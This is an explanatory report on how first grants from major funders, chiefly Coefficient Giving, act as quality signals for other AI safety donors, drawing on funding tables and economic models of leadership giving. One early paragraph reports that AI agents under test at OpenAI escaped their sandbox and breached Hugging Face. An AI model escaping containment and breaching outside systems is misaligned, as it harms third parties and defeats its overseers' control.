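# First Grants from Major Funders as Signals for Later AI Safety Funding

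## Who funds new AI safety organizations

A first grant is the earliest substantial grant that a new organization receives from an institutional funder, such as a foundation. It pays for salaries, computing and rent. It also gives other donors evidence of the organization's quality, because a funder with staff has looked at the organization and decided to back it. Economists call this a signal, an action by an informed party from which others infer what they can't observe themselves. Signals matter a good deal in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because new organizations there have little to show and one funder supplies more than half of the money. That funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

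### What the organizations do, and why they live on grants

Some AI safety organizations do technical research. Redwood Research, for instance, works on "AI control", safety procedures that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. Epoch AI publishes data on how quickly AI systems are improving. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, and BlueDot Impact runs online courses that had trained over 4,500 people by October 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Other groups write policy proposals, or build tests of whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen.

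In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in outside analysts, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on site with two researchers from METR, another safety nonprofit. Redwood could send him because it had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient the previous November, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient had also helped Redwood get started.

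Few customers would pay for AI safety work, because everyone benefits a little when a catastrophe is prevented, whether or not they paid. Coefficient Giving (2025) argues that competing AI companies spend too little on safety because advancing capabilities brings quick rewards, while the risks are distant, uncertain and fall mostly on other people. Coefficient Giving is a funder making the case for its own line of work, but the reasoning is standard public-goods economics. AI companies sometimes pay for outside scrutiny themselves, but an inspector who depends on the inspected company's money has a conflict of interest.

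Most founders of new AI safety nonprofits still need a philanthropist, but there are other sources of funding. Theorem, which builds tools for checking AI-written code, began as a research nonprofit and became a start-up. Governments also fund some research. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has pooled £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI reported more than 800 applications before it named the first 60 grantees.

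### Why early quality is hard to judge

In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a side project of some students connected with a Stanford group on existential risk. The project had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It became MATS, which now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, admits 4 to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Alexander Berger describes the grant in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and says many of the organization's most important grantees looked unpromising at first. He also discloses that his wife works at MATS. Because he is choosing from the successes, his account doesn't show how many equally unpromising projects got a first grant and failed. But it does give a fair picture of how little evidence a donor would have had in 2019.

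Waiting to see how a new organization performs helps funders less than one might hope. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* for would-be founders of safety organizations, Coefficient Giving warns that nonprofits have no equivalent of the revenue that a start-up's investors can watch, that experts in the field disagree on fundamental assumptions, and that the outcome founders are working toward, avoiding a catastrophe, is nearly impossible to measure. Even a for-profit's revenue may not track the result that matters. A funder that works on lead poisoning, by contrast, can measure lead in spices, in paint and eventually in people's blood. Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis less useful for changes in the probability of a global catastrophe, so its staff rely on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another. A charity that achieves nothing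 can also carry on for as long as donors like it, whereas a company that never makes a profit eventually runs out of money.

A shortage of people who can judge projects also limits funding. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that most of this money is held up because only a tiny number of advisers can vet projects. Muehlhauser, who runs a grantmaking team at Coefficient, expected each new hire to move more than $30 million in the first year. He was recruiting at the time, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

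One commenter, who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), was unconvinced. SFF hires people from the community to investigate for a month or two and then distribute millions of dollars on fairly common-sense grounds. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF is doing harm. Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient does hire people straight out of university but needs experienced managers to take them on, and that creating new organizations takes far more time than choosing among applications. He also knew unfavourable things about some of SFF's recent grantees and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have picked them. Neither man had results to compare, so it is unclear how much grant choices improve with longer investigations.

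A large funder does have access to information that others lack. Muehlhauser lists private information about grantees and their effects among Coefficient's advantages. Outsiders can find it hard to learn even the basics. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a public database of funding opportunities, says nobody can tell whether a project is fully funded or will close within months because it lacks $30,000.

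### The funders and their sizes

The most complete public list of funders comes from Manifund, a platform where donors publicly fund projects. The figures below are from the 1 November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Staff numbers are full-time equivalents on AI safety, including support staff. The last column shows which funders accept general applications.

| Funder | 2025 ($M) | Expected 2026 ($M) | Staff | General applications |
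|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 | no |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 | no |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 | no |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 | no |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | 12 | no |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | 10 | yes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 | yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | 1 | no |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 | no |
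| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 1 | yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about 10 | 2 | yes |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 2 | yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | 1 | yes |

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis pools money from over a dozen donors in several countries. SFF distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, and since 2026 also from Dustin Moskovitz. Lightcone Commons is a new pooled fund with some of the same backers. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which closed in August 2026. For years, individuals and very small projects often started with grants from the LTFF. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025.

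Coefficient gave $409 million in 232 public grants in 2025, or 72% of the 2025 column's total of about $566 million. For 2026, it expects to give $1,000 million out of $1,852 million, or 54%. Its share falls even though it expects to more than double its giving, because the other funders together expect to give more than five times as much as in 2025.

Manifund calls many of these numbers best guesses and warns that some money appears in two rows, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot then makes grants. Coefficient's 2025 share changes little under different assumptions. Astralis has no figure for that year, but it said it deployed a little over $30 million in its first 18 months. If $30 million is counted in 2025, Coefficient still has 69%. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical safety, security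 and fieldbuilding in 2025. That total is defined differently, but using it also gives a 69% share.

The 2026 share is much less certain. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November, and without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62%. Forecasts in this field are also far off. For example, SFF expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million.

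A founder unknown to funders can apply for only part of this money. The six funders with a "yes" in the last column expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Longview and Macroscopic mostly find their grantees themselves, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for safety work. Coefficient takes proposals under particular calls, and one of its teams accepts general applications for a narrower field of work. In September 2026 it opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new safety organizations, which offers $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea and $2 million to $20 million for launching it.

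First grants vary widely in size. *Regranting in 2026* describes a $38,000 grant through Manifund to ChinaTalk, which was then a part-time operation on $35,000 a year and had never had outside funding. BlueDot offers $20,000 to $200,000 to help start an organization, along with introductions to Coefficient and Longview. Halcyon Futures, an incubator, gives new nonprofits up to $3 million and says the organizations and companies it helped launch have raised $500 million in follow-on funding from others.

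For its largest grants, Coefficient Giving increasingly decides that an organization should exist and then looks for a founder. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute, 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator. A very large first grant can therefore depend on two people's opinion of a founder and a plan, with no operating history to assess.

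### Who recommends and who gives

Most of the money Coefficient Giving directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and Coefficient's staff investigate and recommend grants. The arrangement grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell; GiveWell (2017) dates Coefficient's independence to June 2017. For most of its history, Coefficient worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), and many outsiders thought the two were one organization. Its change of name on 18 November 2025 marked a turn towards serving more donors, and its programs became funds that others can join. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion across all its causes, including over $200 million from donors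 other than Good Ventures.

Good Ventures sometimes passes on opportunities that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, so the absence of a grant may reflect the donor's decision rather than the evaluators' view. Different funders can also draw on the same donor. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's $63 million main round in 2026, or 46%, and for part of the first Lightcone Commons round. An organization with grants from both Coefficient and SFF may therefore have the support of two sets of evaluators while being funded largely from Moskovitz's fortune.

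Tuna relies on the evaluators. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she said that for a long time she did not feel her colleagues' urgency about AI. The accumulating evidence of AI progress and her trust in the people closest to the work changed that.

When Coefficient Giving asked wealthy people why they did not give more, one of the most common answers was that they doubted their ability to find outstanding opportunities. The number of potential donors may grow. Berger expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds, though this depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Grantees also have reasons to seek out these donors. Coefficient Giving points out that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their budget from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept about one more dollar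 from Good Ventures.

Coefficient is therefore the field's lead funder, the one whose decisions other donors have most reason to take into account. How much can those donors reasonably infer from its first grant to an organization they have never examined? What happens when many of them follow it, including when it is wrong? How does a refusal affect an organization's chances with other donors, who may not know whether Coefficient turned down a proposal or never considered one?

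## How other donors read a first grant

When Coefficient Giving announces a first grant, some donors decide the organization must be good and give to it too. Others decide it has enough money now and look elsewhere. A few who have disagreed with Coefficient before become less interested. Each reaction can be reasonable, because donors can learn something about an organization from a grant, and the grant also changes how much money the organization needs.

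### "It must be good"

Suppose that of 100 new organizations, 20 are strong and 80 are weak. A funder investigates all of them and gives grants to 12 of the strong ones (60%) and 8 of the weak ones (10%). Before the grants, a donor who knew nothing else about an organization would have given it a 20% chance of being strong. If the organization receives a grant, that chance rises to 60%, because 12 of the 20 grantees are strong.

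This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The funder is six times as likely to back a strong organization as a weak one, so a grant multiplies the odds that an organization is strong by six, from 1:4 to 6:4. The result also depends on how many organizations are strong to begin with. If only 5 of the 100 were strong, the same funder would back 3 strong ones and 9 or 10 weak ones, and a grant would raise the chance that an organization is strong to only 24%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find because AI safety funders rarely learn for certain which of their grantees were strong.

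The jump to 60% assumes that the funder investigated, that donors know how high its bar is, and that its aims match theirs.

Suppose the funder thoroughly investigates only half of its 20 grants and makes the other half on tips that are no better than chance. It then backs 8 strong organizations and 12 weak ones, so knowing that an organization got a grant raises the probability that it is strong to 40%. Outsiders usually can't tell how thoroughly a funder investigated. When Coefficient backed Jacob Tsimerman's institute within two weeks, it could check his record as a mathematician but not the institute's, because the institute didn't exist yet.

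A funder's bar can also change. With more money, a funder might back 90% of the strong organizations and 40% of the weak ones, or 18 strong and 32 weak. A grantee would then have a 36% chance of being strong, but donors who remember the old bar would still assume 60%. As Coefficient's giving grows, donors can't easily tell whether it has found more strong organizations or accepted weaker ones.

One funder can also apply different standards to different grants. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) described how Open Philanthropy, then at an early stage, would decide what to recommend. Its usual test was whether a grant looked significantly better than giving the same money to very poor people. Open Philanthropy planned to apply this test less strictly to early grants in an unfamiliar area, and not to apply it when the main purpose of a grant was to learn about the area.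 It also expected to make "exit grants", which give an organization time to adjust after the funder has decided to stop supporting it. A donor who sees only the recipient's name and the amount could mistake any of these grants for a strong endorsement.

Finally, the funder and the donor may want different things. Suppose half of the organizations the funder would call strong also meet the donor's standards, along with one in eight of the others. Then 20 of the 100 are still strong by the donor's standards, but a grant now raises the chance that an organization is one of them only to 35%. If the two sets of standards were unrelated, the chance would stay at 20%.

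The analysis so far treats the funder like a medical test with known error rates. But a funder usually wants other people to support its grantees, so it has a reason to make them look good, which raises the question of why anyone should believe it.

*The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund, 2002) uses a model of charity in general to offer one explanation for why fundraisers like to announce large early gifts. In this explanation, donors don't know which charities are good and can learn this from an announced gift. Earlier economic theory had suggested that announcing gifts was pointless or even harmful. In Hal Varian's 1994 model, the first donor deliberately gives little and leaves the second donor to make up the difference. If the first donor can give again later, this strategy fails, and the charity raises the same amount with or without an announcement.

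Her model has two donors with equal incomes, here called Ann and Ben. Each cares about the money they keep and, if the charity is good, about the total it receives from both of them. (Their satisfaction is the square root of the first amount plus the square root of the second.) The game runs as follows:

1. Chance makes the charity either good or useless, with equal probability. The fundraiser knows which, and the donors don't.
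2. The fundraiser decides whether to announce the first gift.
3. Ann decides whether to pay for an investigation, which would reveal the truth. Ben can't see whether she does.
4. Ann gives. If the fundraiser announces gifts, Ben sees the amount.
5. Ben gives, and Ann can add to her gift at the same time.

Suppose each donor has $100,000. If both knew that the charity was good, each would give about $33,000, for a total of $67,000. Both would be happier if both gave more, but each stops early because part of the benefit of every extra dollar goes to the other, which is the free-rider problem. If neither investigates, each gives about $11,000 to a charity that has an even chance of being useless, for a total of $22,000.

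Now suppose Ann investigates and the fundraiser announces her gift. If the charity is useless, she gives nothing, and Ben correctly infers that it is useless and gives nothing either. If it is good, she gives $43,000, Ben gives about $28,500, and the charity raises $71,500. That is more than it would have raised if everyone had known from the start that it was good.

The charity gets extra money because Ann has to convince Ben that it is good. If Ben accepted a gift of $33,000 as proof, Ann could skip the investigation, give $33,000 anyway and get Ben to do the same. She would like that, because the charity might well be good and Ben would be paying half. Ben therefore can't trust a gift of $33,000. At $43,000, bluffing is no longer worthwhile, because if Ann hasn't investigated, she has an even chance of wasting the money. If she knows that the charity is good, she doesn't run that risk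 and is willing to give $43,000. That is about $10,000 more than she would have given if the charity's quality had been common knowledge. Ben cuts his own gift by about $5,000, so the charity ends up with about $5,000 more.

This works only if investigating costs less than about 19% of Ann's income. If it costs more, nobody investigates, the announcement carries no information, and good and useless charities each raise $22,000. If it costs less than 5% of her income, another outcome is possible, in which good charities make no announcement, Ann investigates and gives almost half of her income, and Ben gives nothing. Vesterlund considers this outcome less likely because a good charity would raise more by announcing.

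In the model, Ben never investigates for himself after an announcement, even if he can. He would pay to investigate only if he thought Ann hadn't. But if Ben was going to investigate, Ann would prefer to do so too and pretend she hadn't, so that he paid more. Ben can work this out, so he concludes that Ann has already investigated and doesn't pay for his own investigation. If a field worked like this, everyone's knowledge of a new organization would come from a single investigation.

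Two of the model's conditions fit AI safety only partly. Ben has to know who gave, how much, and roughly what an investigation would have cost that person. Coefficient's public grants show the first two, but outsiders can only guess at the third. Vesterlund also expected that, if donors had different incomes, good charities would approach the richest one first, so donors would infer that a charity that went to someone else was bad. That inference would be unfair in AI safety, because a founder who starts with a smaller funder may have had no way to apply to Coefficient.

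In Vesterlund's basic model a bad charity is worthless, and a leader who discovers this has no reason to hide it. Andreoni (2006), in *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising*, examined a harder case, in which a charity may be worthless, fairly good or very good. A leader who finds a fairly good charity wants other donors to think it is very good, because they would then give more and she would benefit. The other donors know this, so the gift she would normally make to a very good charity won't convince them. She has to give so much that exaggerating wouldn't be worth the cost if the charity were only fairly good.

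The richest donor leads, because giving is the smallest sacrifice for her. For the same reason, she has to give more than a poorer leader would to be believed. Andreoni thought that foundations could also lead, since they have fixed budgets and other uses for the money. A very large grant from one of them could be a "stamp of approval" for other donors. He also considered whether the leader could save money by paying for the others to investigate, and concluded that they would refuse, because if they stay uninformed, the leader has to convince them with a large gift and they can give less themselves.

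By this reasoning, the size of a grant matters only relative to what the funder has. Project Tailwind's top award for developing an idea, $2 million, is 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026. A grant like that is evidence that the organization cleared Coefficient's bar, but little evidence of how far above the bar it was. The $160 million for Resolution is 16% of a year's giving, and Coefficient would hardly spend that much on a project it thought barely good enough. Size is still an imperfect guide, because some good projects are cheap and an organization that needs computing power costs more than one that writes policy papers.

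A recommendation is easier to exaggerate when no grant backs it. Coefficient Giving says it can typically point other donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Good Ventures has chosen not to support some of these projects, so a donor who takes the advice may have no grant to go by, only Coefficient's judgment and its wish to keep a good reputation.

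Other donors can also learn about a charity from the terms of a gift. *Informative fundraising*, a preliminary draft by Krasteva and Saboury (2018), models a charity that chooses between unconditional seed money and a matching gift, which grows with what other people give. If the lead donor certainly knows the charity's quality, a match works better because it discourages free riding. If she may not have investigated, good charities ask for seed money more often than bad ones do, and other donors come to see seed money as a good sign. The effect should be strongest for new charities, which still have to convince people of their value.

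These are models of charity in general, and none uses data from AI safety. In them, investigation is also perfectly reliable, so Ann either knows the truth or knows that she doesn't. But a funder of new AI safety organizations can investigate carefully, make a large grant, and still be wrong.

### "It no longer needs me"

A donor can accept that a grant shows an organization is excellent and still give it less, or nothing, because someone else has already given. Economists call this crowding out.

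GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) uses two donors, Alice and Bob, to describe the problem. Each would be willing to provide all the money a charity can use. If either hears that the other is about to give, they can keep their money or spend it on something else, and the charity will be just as well off. Each therefore has a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to go first. GiveWell's preferred solution was for both to be honest and pay half each.

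A donor had recently told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6.3 million, while the donor wanted it to get up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the donor's gift towards its own figure, it would have recommended $1 million less from everyone else, and SCI would have received $6.3 million. If the donor had not told GiveWell about the gift until the end of the season, SCI would have received about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these two totals, at $6.8 million, so the donor's $1 million added about $500,000 to SCI's income.

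Crowding out isn't always a loss. Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on GiveWell's post, pointed out that if Alice and Bob have similar values and trust each other's judgment, it shouldn't matter which of them funds a charity. If Bob funds it, Alice can fund the next best thing they find together. Her money does less good if she leaves it in the bank, or if her second choice is much worse than her first.

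A large funder doesn't pay for everything worth doing, so a small donor's money can still be useful, even when it goes to a project the funder already backs. If the donor's $1,000 replaces $1,000 of the funder's money, and the funder spends that on the next project on its list, the donor has in effect paid for the next project. Small donors can nonetheless talk themselves out of giving altogether by reasoning that a project probably isn't good if the funder hasn't backed it, and doesn't need them if the funder has. The argument for giving nothing is stronger when the funder has more money than it can find uses for, since the $1,000 may then sit unspent for years.

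A lead funder can influence how much crowding out takes place. In 2015, GiveWell compared three policies for Good Ventures. Under the first, which GiveWell called "funging", Good Ventures would wait to see what other donors gave and then fill the remaining gap, so a dollar from another donor would add nothing to the charity's income. Under the second, it would match every dollar from other donors, so each would add two dollars. Under the third, it would pay a fixed share of the gap regardless of what others gave, so each dollar from another donor would add one dollar.

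Filling every funding gap would get the most money to good charities at first but give other donors a reason to leave. Open Philanthropy (2016) discussed this concern with the economist S. Nageeb Ali. Matching other donors' gifts would encourage them to give, but would let other people decide how much Good Ventures gave and to whom. GiveWell settled on paying half of most gaps and all of the most important ones, which came to $24.9 million that year. It dropped this approach in 2016.

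*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* criticizes the even split because Good Ventures was so much richer than the other donors that its fair share was probably over 80%. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging (2016)* raises a different problem, that an unfilled gap may still be there the following year. Suppose a charity is $100,000 short in December. If a small donor doesn't fill the gap, the $100,000 becomes part of next year's gap, and the large funder pays half of it then. So the small donor's $100,000 adds only $50,000, and less if the remaining half carries over again. GiveWell had noticed the link between years but thought it was weak because charities' situations change so much from one year to the next.

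Many AI safety grantees don't want to depend on a single funder, which often limits the share of their funding that a large funder can provide. Policy groups care about this most, because their funders affect how other people see them. A right-of-center group benefits from recognizably right-of-center funders, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European ones. When an outside donation lets a grantee with this concern accept an extra dollar from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving describes that dollar as an implicit match. It has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

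How the limit works in practice makes a large difference. For example, a new organization might need $1 million and want no more than 50% of its money to come from Coefficient. The table shows how much it would have in total under three policies Coefficient might follow.

| Other donors give | Coefficient matches them, up to $500,000 | Coefficient gives $500,000 regardless | Coefficient fills the remaining gap |
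|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $200,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The implicit match exists only in the second column, where the 50% limit applies to the money that the organization actually raises. Each dollar from other donors then allows the organization to accept another dollar from Coefficient, until the total reaches $1 million. Once other donors have given $500,000, any more they give replaces Coefficient's money instead of attracting it. If they give $700,000, the organization needs only $300,000 from Coefficient. If the organization accepted up to two thirds of its money from Coefficient, each dollar from other donors would allow it to accept $2 from Coefficient, and it would need only about $333,000 from other donors to reach $1 million.

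If no other donor follows, a strict limit leaves the organization with nothing. This matters for a first grant because a new organization often has no other donors yet. If Coefficient gives $500,000 regardless, the founders can run the project at half the planned size, or at full size for half as long. Coefficient then provides 50% of the planned budget but 100% of the income, so the limit has failed in the sense the founders cared about. If Coefficient would pay the whole $1 million when nobody else gave, another donor's dollar would add nothing.

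A donor therefore has to guess what Coefficient would do. A dollar adds $2 if Coefficient sets a strict limit and nothing if it promises to fill the gap. If the two seem equally likely, a dollar adds $1 on average, the same as a gift with no match.

The public evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy's limit on its share of an organization's funding is fairly soft. In March 2017, it wrote that it typically avoided providing more than half, because the organization would then depend on it too much. But Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, later told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that Open Philanthropy had only ever been nervous about exceeding half. He said that it supplied more than half of the money of many organizations in the effective altruism community, and sometimes 95%. He thought that other people's donations did lead Open Philanthropy to give more, but not dollar for dollar. Sometimes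 it instead calculated a fair share based on how much of the available money it controlled, and that share was often about two thirds.

The 2025 totals also imply that many grantees received well over half of their money from Coefficient. The other funders on Manifund's list gave about $157 million. If every grantee had capped Coefficient's share of its funding at 50%, Coefficient could have given no more than that, but it gave $409 million. Governments and most individual donors aren't on the list, but they would have had to give the same organizations about $250 million more to make up the difference.

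Funders in other fields have had similar trouble with conditions they don't want to enforce. The Kresge Foundation made large grants to charities on the condition that they raise matching money from others. Andreoni found that in 2000 Kresge withdrew only 0.62% of nearly $108 million in pledges because a charity had missed its target. Donors who know this will treat such a pledge as money the charity already has. The low figure may also mean that most charities met their targets, perhaps with the extra time and coaching that Kresge was said to offer.

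Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, writes that if an organization lost Coefficient's support, there is often no other funder who could become its majority funder. He acknowledges that he stands to gain if donors spread their money around, because he runs an advisory firm for donors and manages a fund. He also says that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder. On Manifund's figures, it gave about 12 times as much as SFF in 2025 but only 7 times as much as Longview, and in 2026 it expects to give 4 times as much as the OpenAI Foundation. His main point still holds for organizations with large budgets. Longview could easily take over funding for a $1 million organization, but one that spends $30 million a year would need half of what Longview gave to AI safety in 2025.

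### "This funder's taste is not mine"

Michael Dickens, an individual donor who publishes his reasons for giving, wrote when considering AI policy organizations that, as a rule of thumb, he didn't want to support anything Open Philanthropy had funded. He thought there was an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy had bad judgment on AI policy. As far as he could see, it didn't want to fund policy groups that openly put preventing human extinction first, or groups that worked against AI companies. He wanted to support groups that did both. So when Open Philanthropy backed a policy group, he took this as a sign that the group had chosen a strategy he didn't expect to work.

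A reader called Dickens's position bizarre. They could understand ignoring Open Philanthropy's opinion, but not treating its support as a strong reason against an organization. "Reversed stupidity is not intelligence", they wrote, meaning that a claim isn't true just because an unreliable person believes the opposite. They also asked whether Dickens saw AI policy as a tug of war, with groups on each side undoing the other's work. It would have made more sense to them if he had argued that the groups Open Philanthropy passed over needed the money more.

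Dickens replied that he had a lot of respect for the people at Open Philanthropy but thought they were making some critical mistakes. When the reader summarized his view, he said the summary was about right but overstated his confidence. He didn't know of any strategy that Open Philanthropy had explicitly ruled out, and he took its support as weak to moderate evidence against an organization being one of his top choices, though the organization might still do good work. In the end the grants hardly affected his decision, because he had looked at what each organization was doing and no longer needed to guess from its funders. The reader still had doubts about his premises but agreed that his position was reasonable if one accepted them.

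To sort out the disagreement, imagine 100 policy groups. Forty of them use a strategy that Dickens believes in, and half of those are well run, so he would want to support 20. Open Philanthropy dislikes the strategy but is good at spotting competent people. It backs 4 of the 20 well-run groups that use the strategy, 1 of the 20 badly run ones, and 20 of the other 60 groups. If Dickens knows only that a group has a grant, the chance that he would want to support it falls from 20% to 16%, or 4 in 25. But if he has also read the group's website and likes its strategy, the grant raises that chance from 50% to 80%, or 4 in 5.

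A donor can often learn an organization's strategy in an afternoon. Finding out whether the founder is competent or whether former colleagues trust them is much harder, and a funder with staff may well know more about that. Someone who shares Dickens's opinion of Open Philanthropy's strategy could therefore still learn something from its grants after reading about the organization's plans. The example assumes that Open Philanthropy judges competence well even when it dislikes the strategy, which Dickens might not accept. If Open Philanthropy backed groups with his preferred strategy only when they were timid, a grant would still be a bad sign after he had read about the group's plans.

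It is unclear from the exchange how accurately Dickens described Open Philanthropy's preferences. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged a different limit, that some conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures. It has also said that it was slow to recognize that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and that it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting such work independently. So there are gaps in its funding that donors with different views can reasonably look for. But Dickens's objection concerned AI policy, so he has little reason to count a first grant against a technical group that studies, say, how to keep a misbehaving model under control.

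## Whether the funder's name or its money brings later grants

Organizations that receive a first grant often raise more money afterwards. Halcyon Futures reports $500 million in follow-on funding, but some of the organizations that raised it would probably have found other backers without Halcyon, and nobody can tell from the total how many.

Three things could explain why grantees raise more than other organizations. The funder may have picked organizations that were going to succeed anyway, which researchers call selection. The money may have paid for work that impressed later donors. Or later donors may have trusted the funder's judgment and followed it, which is called the certification effect.

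A founder would benefit as much from $200,000 from an unknown donor as from $200,000 from Coefficient Giving if later grants depend mostly on the money. If they depend mostly on the funder's name, a small grant from Coefficient could bring in more later funding than a large one from an unknown donor.

Selection alone can produce a large gap in later fundraising between grantees and other organizations. In the earlier example of 100 organizations, a funder backs 12 of the 20 strong ones and 8 of the 80 weak ones. Suppose a grant has no effect on later fundraising, and half of the strong organizations and a tenth of the weak ones eventually find other donors. Then 34% of the grantees find other donors, compared with 14% of the rest. Someone who saw only those two percentages might conclude that a grant more than doubles an organization's chances.

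To find out what a grant really does, researchers have to choose carefully which groups to compare.

| Groups compared | What the difference between them includes |
|---|---|
| All funded and all unfunded organizations | Selection, money and certification |
| Applicants just above and just below a funder's cut-off | Money and certification |
| The same gift from a named funder and from an anonymous one | Certification |
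| Similar applicants with and without a seal of approval that brings no money | Certification |
| Similar applicants with and without a grant that other donors never hear about | Money |

Secret grants are hard to study, so researchers usually estimate the effect of money indirectly. They measure the combined effect of money and certification, then look for signs of whether certification contributed to it.

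### The same gift with and without a name

Karlan and List (2020), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, tested the effect of a funder's name while keeping the money the same. They worked with TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build businesses and farms. In December 2009, TechnoServe wrote to 61,466 people in the United States who had given to other charities but never to TechnoServe. Every letter offered to match each dollar given with $2. Half the letters named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the source of the match, and the other half mentioned an anonymous donor.

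Over the next three months, 1.06% of the people who saw the Gates name gave, compared with 0.84% of the others. Letters with the name raised $0.44 each, 42% more than the $0.31 raised by letters without it. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, but the amounts were small. The name brought in 68 more donors and about $4,000.

The name mainly affected about 16,000 people whose addresses came from Accion and Freedom from Hunger, two poverty charities that the Gates Foundation had supported. It raised the share who gave by about 0.5 percentage points in this group and by 0.1 points among everyone else, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate survey, 43% of people who had given to international poverty charities said they knew what causes the foundation supported, compared with 28% of other people. So a funder's name may influence donors most when they know something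 about the funder. But Karlan and List acknowledge that people who give to poverty charities may differ from other donors in other ways.

The difference lasted, with 0.70% of the Gates group and 0.53% of the anonymous group giving from the fourth month to the seventh year. Karlan and List thought this might show a lasting belief in TechnoServe's quality, but almost all of these people had already given in the first three months. Only three people in the Gates group, and nobody in the anonymous group, first gave after that. TechnoServe had rented the addresses and could keep writing only to people who had responded, so the difference may have lasted simply because its mailing list included more people from the Gates group.

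Readers might also have found an anonymous donor off-putting. To check whether the Gates match attracted people, TechnoServe offered it to half of 51,971 previous donors and offered the other half no match. Of those offered the match, 0.86% gave, compared with 0.47% of the others. This supports the idea that the Gates match attracted people, but the test can't separate the effect of the foundation's name from that of the match, and previous donors may react differently from strangers.

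Karlan and List then tested whether the name changed people's opinion of the charity. In 2020, nearly 1,000 Americans read a short description of TechnoServe and rated its likely quality. Some also read that the Gates Foundation was one of its largest donors, others read that an anonymous donor was, and a control group read neither. In the control group, 27% thought TechnoServe was very good or excellent. Among people who read about the Gates Foundation, the figure was 35% according to the paper's introduction, while the results section reports an increase of 7 percentage points. The standard error of that increase was 4 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. On the full scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.04 in the control group and only 0.02 higher among people who read about the Gates Foundation.

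Half of the people who read about a large donor also read a sentence saying that the donor's staff had researched TechnoServe's costs and benefits. If the Gates name impresses people because they assume the foundation investigates carefully, this sentence should have made them at least as confident. The name raised the share of high ratings by 9 percentage points without the sentence and by 6 with it. The survey was too small to show whether the two effects really differ, but Karlan and List accept that the result weakens their case.

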